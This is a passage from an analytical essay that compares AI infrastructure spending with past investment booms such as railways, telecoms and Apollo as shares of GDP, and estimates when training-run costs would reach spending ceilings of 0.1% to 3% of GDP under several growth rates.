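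| British railways | Railway investment | 1840s | 7% |
| US housing | Housing investment | 2005 | 6.6% |
| US railways | Railways' capital spending | early 1870s | nearly 6% |
| US information technology | Business investment in equipment and software | late 2000 | 4.6% |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | All their capital expenditure, worldwide | 2026, still rising | 2.4% |
| US telecoms | Telecoms companies' capital spending | 2000 | 1.2% |
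| US electric power | Structures only, from 1929 | 1930 | 0.4% |
| Apollo | Federal spending on the programme | 1966 | 0.4% |

Telecoms, the smallest of these private booms with a reliable figure, took three times Apollo's peak share of GDP. Limiting a whole industry to 1% of GDP would have ruled out all of them.

The rows for information technology and telecoms cover the same years but make AI look very different in size. AI is already twice the size of the telecoms boom, but telecoms companies were only part of the investment boom of the 1990s, when other firms were also buying computers and software. On that broader measure, Fox found that the United States was investing 4.4% of GDP in mid-2025, slightly below the peak of 2000, though much of that investment had nothing to do with AI.

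### Kedrosky's 20%

In July 2025 Paul Kedrosky wrote that spending on AI data centres was probably around 20% of the railway peak as a share of GDP, and rising quickly (quoted in Willison 2025). He put AI at 1.2% of GDP and the railways at 6%, and Ulmer's data support the railway figure. But railway investment stayed near that peak only briefly, and AI spending had already reached half the average railway share for the 1870s and 1880s.

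Other estimates for 2025 lie on both sides of Kedrosky's, and those for 2026 are much higher.

| Estimate | What it counts | Share of GDP | Share of the railway peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS economists, mid-2025 | Data centres in the United States | 0.5% | 8% |
| BIS economists, mid-2025 | The same, plus factories for chips and other electronics | 1% | 17% |
| Kedrosky, 2025 | AI data centres | 1.2% | 20% |
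| Jens Nordvig of Exante Data, 2025 | AI data centres, extrapolated from Nvidia's revenue | 1.3% | 22% |
| Slok, 2025 | Capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies | 1.4% | 23% |
| TS Lombard, 2026 | AI and data centres in the United States | 2% | 33% |
| Four largest companies, 2026 | All capital expenditure, worldwide | 2.4% | 40% |
| Analysts' consensus, 2027–2029 | Capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies | about 3% a year | 50% |

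The economists in the first two rows work for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) started from official data on data-centre construction and assumed that the equipment inside costs three times as much as the building. Their figure is low partly because it leaves out what American companies build abroad. The estimate from the consultancy TS Lombard also covers only the United States. In *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*, Roeloffs (2026) reports that the firm attributes more than 80% of a world total of $800 billion to the country. That is at least $640 billion, or 2.1% of a GDP of $30.5 trillion.

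Kedrosky's 20% was therefore a fair estimate for 2025, and the figure for 2026 is between a third and two-fifths. The World Bank equates AI's 2% with the share for American railways in the 1860s, before the peak in Ulmer's data. It also says 2% is more than double the telecoms peak, which doesn't fit a peak of 1.2%.

According to Semafor's *AI spending boom could end in global bust, report says* (2026), the BIS's annual report showed that AI had dwarfed the spread of both railways and the internet. Yet Aldasoro and colleagues had written in January that the rise in AI investment was only half as large, relative to GDP, as the rise in information technology investment during the 1990s. They put Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s and Australia's later mining boom at more than five times the size of the AI boom. Part of the disagreement arises because their data end in mid-2025, and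 AI spending has roughly doubled since. On Slok's figures, data-centre investment will have risen by 2.5% of GDP between 2023 and 2027, which would exceed the 1990s rise in information technology investment. But none of the estimates in the table comes near the railways' peak share of GDP, so AI can have dwarfed the railways only in dollars or on some other measure.

### One project, one year, one run

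Apollo was a single programme, while the AI total covers rival companies that build similar data centres for many purposes, so one company's budget is a fairer comparison. Spending at Apollo's peak share of GDP would come to about $122 billion a year today. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each plan to invest more than that in 2026, though none of them spends it all on one goal.

A share of GDP also means little without a stated period. Carey's 1% was a total for several years, whereas the figures for AI and the railways are yearly. On a discussion forum, a user called tripletao suspected that a claim that railways had taken 20% of GDP also described several years' investment. The user quoted a paper on British railways in which £170 million came close to 20% of GDP, with most of it spent over about four years. That is around 5% a year.

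The largest difference is between the cost of one training run and the industry's total spending. Carey and Cotra set their ceilings for a single run, and even GPT-6 Astra cost at most 0.003% of GDP. A report that total AI spending has passed 1% of GDP is therefore no evidence that their ceilings were too low.

### An Apollo every ten months

In a popular claim about the size of the AI boom, Derek Thompson compared the $400 billion that technology companies were expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025 with the roughly $300 billion that Apollo cost after inflation. He concluded that the companies had to fund a new Apollo programme "not every 10 years, but every 10 months".

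At $400 billion a year, $300 billion lasts nine months. The ten months fit better with The Planetary Society's total of $338 billion, which includes the other programmes that prepared for the landings, such as the Gemini flights. But the number of months depends much more on how one converts the dollars of the 1960s. Casey Dreier, who compiled the society's data, calculated that a lunar effort taking the same share of the economy would have cost $717 billion in 2020, or 3.4% of GDP. The same share today would be about $1.04 trillion.

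The table shows how long AI investment takes to match each version of the cost, at Thompson's $400 billion a year and at the $730 billion the four companies expect to spend in 2026.

| Version of the cost | Cost today | Time at $400 billion a year | Time at $730 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo alone, general inflation | about $145 billion | 4 months | 2 months |
| Apollo alone, NASA's price index | $309 billion | 9 months | 5 months |
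| Whole lunar effort, NASA's price index | $338 billion | 10 months | 6 months |
| Whole lunar effort, same share of GDP | about $1.04 trillion | 31 months | 17 months |

The last row is the best guide to the burden on the country, because the American economy is now so much larger. By that measure, the companies were spending the equivalent of the Apollo program every two and a half years in 2025, and now do so about every year and a half. The claim overstates the burden roughly threefold, but it is right that AI investment now exceeds Apollo's spending on any yearly measure.

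Thompson says how long the money takes to add up, so he does not confuse a total with a yearly flow, but he still compares an industry with a single project. AI spending could also pass Apollo's without being near its limit, because a data centre can help to pay for the next one if enough customers use it, whereas the Moon landings brought in no revenue to fund more landings.

### Where the megaproject view holds up

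A very large training run does resemble a megaproject, because one organisation has to find the machines and commit them for months before it knows how good the model will be. Rival firms' combined spending can reach 2% of GDP, but it can't all go into a single run unless they pool their chips. A $100 billion run would have to be within the means of one company, alliance or state, so the railways' 6% is far too high a limit for a run.

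AI equipment also wears out or becomes obsolete much faster than rails do. Kedrosky made this point alongside his estimate: "we aren't building century-long infrastructure". Fox notes that Americans still rely on some railway infrastructure from 1873 and on fibre-optic cable from the late 1990s. The difference affects how long spending can stay at a high share of GDP. Replacing assets worth 10% of GDP takes 0.25% of GDP a year if they last forty years, but 2% if they last five. For data centres, with three-quarters of the cost in equipment that lasts five years and the rest in buildings that last forty, the figure is about 1.6%. Railways could cut their investment to almost nothing for a few years and keep running trains, whereas an AI company that stopped buying chips would soon have little computing power worth selling.

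The private booms also ended badly more often than not. Fortune (2026) notes that the canal boom of the 1830s, the British railway bubble of the 1840s and the dot-com boom each ended in a recession. When the telecoms boom collapsed in 2002, companies were using only 2.7% of the fibre they had laid, according to the World Bank, and 23 of them went bankrupt. The World Bank compares the claim that the internet was doubling every 100 days with OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time for compute, which it treats as a measure of demand. But OpenAI was measuring the compute used in record training runs, and that trend had broken by 2020. A company that planned its data centres around it would repeat the telecoms companies' mistake of building too much.

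Competition may push investment too high. In *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul modelled AI as a contest for a few dominant positions, in which firms commit money early to get ahead of each other. In the model, they invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, and around three times as much where demand responds less to price. The result depends on a few winners taking most of the revenue, which is not yet confirmed. Wachter and Wachter argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology companies could go bankrupt unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending, which was $380 billion in 2025.

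An investment boom doesn't have to end in a crash. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, describes the British railway mania of the 1830s as wildly speculative but profitable for investors. It took investment comparable to $2 trillion in the American economy of 2010, or about 13% of a year's GDP. The mania of the 1840s was a disaster for investors but left the country with a useful network. The booms that did collapse had reached very different sizes, from 1.2% of GDP for telecoms to 7% for British railways, so investors don't lose confidence at any particular share of GDP.

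Governments could still fund AI as a strategic programme, and the comparison with Apollo would then apply directly. The conditions Stine identified for Apollo and the Manhattan Project could all return: a foreign rival, a goal the state can define, and a government that wants the result for its own use. A programme at Apollo's peak share, $122 billion, would add only about a sixth to what the four companies already invest, but a state could devote the whole sum to one system without earning it back. That would pay for more than a hundred runs like Astra's at rental prices, or a data centre about eleven times as expensive as the one Astra needed.

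## When a limit of 1% of GDP would bind at today's growth

One per cent of US GDP, the ceiling that Carey set for governments and Cotra for the long run, is now about $305 billion. That is 300 to 600 times the cost of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive training run with a published estimate, which cost $500 million to $1 billion at rental prices. Given a growth rate, Carey's formula converts this gap into the date when the limit would bind.

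The table starts from $750 million in September 2026, the middle of Infobae's range for Astra, and uses three growth rates. The fastest, 3.5-fold a year, is Epoch AI's current figure for the cost of training runs. The middle rate, 2.4-fold, is Cottier and colleagues' figure for growth since 2016. The slowest, 1.9-fold, is the rate at which the hardware cost of the leading systems rose between 2019 and 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues. It is also the middle of the range for annual growth from GPT-4 to Astra, 1.7- to 2.1-fold.

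| Ceiling | Costs grow 3.5-fold a year | 2.4-fold a year | 1.9-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of GDP ($31 billion) | 3.0 years (2029) | 4.2 years (2030) | 5.8 years (2032) |
| 0.4% of GDP ($122 billion) | 4.1 years (2030) | 5.8 years (2032) | 7.9 years (2034) |
| 1% of GDP ($305 billion) | 4.8 years (2031) | 6.9 years (2033) | 9.4 years (2036) |
| 3% of GDP ($915 billion) | 5.7 years (2032) | 8.1 years (2034) | 11.1 years (2037) |

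Starting from $500 million or $1 billion instead moves the dates by three to eight months. If GDP grows 3% a year, a run reaches 1% of it one to five months later.

The height of the ceiling matters more than it did in 2018 because spending now takes longer to grow tenfold. At Carey's growth rates, a tenfold higher ceiling delayed the limit by 1.1 to 1.4 years, and raising the ceiling from 0.1% to 3% of GDP delayed it by about two years. A tenfold higher ceiling now adds 1.8 years at the fastest rate in the table and 3.6 years at the slowest, and going from 0.1% to 3% adds 2.7 to 5.3 years. Raising the ceiling from 0.4% to 1% of GDP added about five months in 2018 and now adds nine to 17 months. Carey's conclusion would have held even if his ceiling were wrong by a factor of ten, but a forecaster today needs to justify the ceiling they choose.

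### The machines reach the ceiling first

All these dates are based on the rental price of one run, but Astra's chips would need a data centre costing about $11 billion, which is 11 to 22 times that run's rental price. At that ratio, a run of the same length that cost $305 billion to rent would need data centres worth $3.4 trillion to $6.7 trillion, or 11% to 22% of a year's GDP.

A longer run needs fewer machines, but there is a practical limit to how long a run can last. Pilz and colleagues note that the largest runs have been getting 1.4 times longer every year, and on this trend would last 16 months in 2030, which is longer than is sensible. Even a 16-month run at the ceiling would need machines worth about $1 trillion.

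If the 1% applies to the purchase price, the limit would bind much sooner. A gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion, and the largest, Colossus 2, is nearly that big. At 1.9-fold growth a year, the largest data centre would cost 1% of GDP around the beginning of 2030. People who now ask how long the growth in compute can last mostly use the purchase price of the machines, which Thompson and colleagues and Pesenti never did.

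### What a government could buy

The two-level limit of 2018, first companies and then governments, still appears in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS. The report projected that large technology companies alone could fund training compute of about 1,000 times GPT-4's by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Further growth might need spending on a scale that only governments had managed before.

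In July 2025 Epoch AI asked what such spending would buy. It imagined a project started by the US government that would pool the private sector's AI chips and invest as large a share of GDP as NASA did at the peak of Apollo, about $244 billion a year. It assumed the money and political support would be available and looked for physical obstacles.

Three years of spending at that rate, with 80% of the money going to hardware that improves by 30% a year, would pay for a 100-day run of 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP. Based on the trend in Nvidia's sales, the project would instead have the computing capacity of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips. Under the first estimate's other assumptions, that capacity would produce 1.9×10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. This is close to Epoch AI's headline figure of 2×10²⁹ by the end of 2027, though Epoch AI elsewhere gives 3×10²⁹ for the same chips. A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would be about 10,000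 times the size of GPT-4's.

The project would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City's average of 5.7, but chips would run short before power did. Epoch AI thought the power need manageable because power companies had newly planned 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired plants for 2027, equipment for 7.4 gigawatts would cost only about $8 billion, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first.

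Three years at $244 billion come to $732 billion, about what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest in 2026 alone. A government could still pool resources, which Epoch AI thought would make the largest project four to five times bigger even without extra power. Two of Epoch AI's own doubts seem serious to me. Developers usually need trial runs before a large jump in scale, and those take time however much money there is. The most likely cause of such a project might also be a conflict over Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made, so the chip supply could be cut off just as the money became available.

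### A $200 billion supercomputer

Pilz and colleagues extended the trends of 2019 to 2025, without any assumption about government involvement. They started from xAI's Colossus, which in March 2025 had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and drew 300 megawatts. If the trends continued, the leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. The buildings would add about $90 billion.

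*Trends in AI Supercomputers* judges the spending plausible based on company announcements. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and Amazon's cloud business more than $100 billion, while OpenAI's Stargate project was to spend up to $500 billion over four years. The chips would take between 1% and 27% of the world's chip output in 2030. The paper expects power to be the main obstacle, since 9 gigawatts is the output of nine nuclear reactors and far more than any industrial site uses. Developers could get around this by splitting a run between several sites. Beyond that, the paper concludes that further growth depends on whether AI earns enough to justify the investment.

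So far the largest systems have run ahead of this projection. It put the largest system in June 2026 at 500,000 H100-equivalents and 600 megawatts, whereas Colossus 2 has about 1.5 million and approaches a gigawatt, though the two figures may not count H100-equivalents in the same way. But a $200 billion system would not necessarily be used in full for a single training run. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned system has consistently been about ten times as fast as the largest training run required.

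### Why the money might slow

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, thinks funding will run out first. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) he compared the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the one OpenAI expected to have at Abilene, Texas, in 2026. The newer one was about 160 times faster, or 3.55-fold growth a year. Compute per dollar grew roughly 1.4-fold a year, and most of the rest came from spending, which he estimated grew 2.35-fold a year.

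At that pace, the cost of a system would rise from $22–28 billion in 2026 to $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov called "borderline plausible". By 2030 it would reach $770 billion, and he thought nobody would pay that unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Without that success, compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, and repeating the 2,000-fold rise in compute he expected between 2022 and 2028 would take another 22 years.

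Nesov's readers challenged his 22-year figure with arguments about supply. One expected Nvidia's profit margins to shrink, which would make data centres 30% to 60% cheaper, and Nesov answered that this would save less than three years. Another based the estimate on factory output instead of budgets and got growth of about 1.56-fold a year after the slowdown, which is faster than Nesov's 1.4-fold but less than half the present rate. A reader who agreed with him about money added that chip factories would run out of capacity around 2028 anyway.

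The $140 billion figure left out buildings and power supply. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* later put the cost of Abilene at $40 billion to $45 billion with both included, and the same growth from there leads to about $235 billion in 2028. Nesov's more recent notes describe a more gradual slowdown. He expects the models of 2031 to train on 10 gigawatts, up from 300 megawatts in 2026, and to use 200 times the compute, an increase of 2.9-fold a year. At $38 billion a gigawatt, that system would cost about $380 billion.

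Spending growth can also slow without reaching any limit. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, investors will fund a tenfold expansion, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide again, rather than fund a thousandfold expansion at once. Each step takes longer than the last. A company can buy up to $1 billion of chips in about half a year, but a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and spending $300 billion requires new chip factories that take four to five. OpenAI had about $15 billion of computing equipment, and the stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but the delays push that to about 2035.

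I think this assumes investors are more patient than they are. Since then, OpenAI's compute spending has grown faster than that, and Anthropic has committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing without waiting to see what each step earned. Ordering years ahead removes much of the delay but makes the loss far larger if customers don't come.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argued in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) that steady gains can't last if they need exponentially growing inputs, and that compute will soon matter about half as much to progress as it has since 2020. One reason he gave is the rising cost of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks whose answers can be checked. Developers could scale it up cheaply while it used a small part of the training compute. Ord thought it was about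 one tenfold increase away from using as much compute as the rest of training. At that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would multiply the whole training bill by 5.5.

Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+", though he said a new way of using compute might emerge in time. In an interview that July, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he added that some of the growth had come from moving existing chip production to AI, which can happen only once. He names no maximum sum. He argues that each extra dollar will buy less, which would apply even to a company with unlimited credit.

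The next table puts the other projections on the old scale, as a share of one year's GDP.

| Projection | Cost | Share of GDP | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, national project, three years' spending | $732 billion | 2.4% | Chips |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, June 2030, with buildings | $290 billion | 1.0% | Power |
| *Slowdown After 2028*, system of 2028 | $140 billion | 0.5% | Borderline funding |
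| *Slowdown After 2028*, system of 2030 | $770 billion | 2.5% | Funding |
| Epoch AI, OpenAI's stock around 2030 | $1 trillion | 3.3% | Lead times |

Nesov's limit falls between 0.5% and 2.5% of GDP, a range that includes 1%, though he did not base it on any megaproject. The agreement is partly accidental, because his figures are purchase prices, while Carey and Cotra estimated the cost of the training run.

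### Could AI raise the ceiling?

Economic growth from AI would delay the ceiling very little if the limit stayed at 1% of GDP, though people often reply that a larger economy would raise the limit. If AI made the economy 10% larger, the ceiling would rise to about $336 billion, and with training costs growing 2.4-fold a year, a run would reach it five or six weeks later. Even if output started growing 30% a year tomorrow, the roughly tenfold acceleration that Cotra called transformative, a run would reach the ceiling only about three years later.

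The stronger version of the argument is that success would persuade people to spend a larger share of GDP. That depends on revenue. A $305 billion system that lasts five years has to bring in about $80 billion a year after running costs to give investors a 10% return. Anthropic's revenue was running at $67 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, before any costs. One company could therefore plausibly support such a system within a few years, but only if its sales kept growing at roughly their recent pace.

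OpenAI has published a chart in which its compute and revenue both roughly triple each year, and argued that compute growth drives revenue growth. Ord found it implausible that tripling compute would reliably triple revenue, because halving a language model's prediction error takes about 20 doublings of compute. He suspected that growing revenue simply let the company buy more compute. The spending limit rises with revenue in either case, but if Ord is right, a company couldn't raise its own limit just by training a bigger model. Anthropic's figures don't fit either explanation well, since its revenue has lately grown far faster than its compute costs.

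National statistics are a poorer guide for now. Building data centres counts towards GDP, so a construction boom would raise growth even if the AI inside them were useless. Faster output growth at firms that use AI but don't build it would be much better evidence that AI is useful.

The ceiling might also stop the growth in compute before AI has enlarged the economy. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. In the model, spending on compute also drives progress in algorithms, so slower growth in compute would slow the improvements that were supposed to bring in the extra money. The model assumes that AI cannot rapidly improve itself through better software alone. If abilities kept rising at the old rate through a year or two of slower growth in compute, that assumption would look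 wrong, and the case that AI could lift the ceiling by itself would be much stronger.
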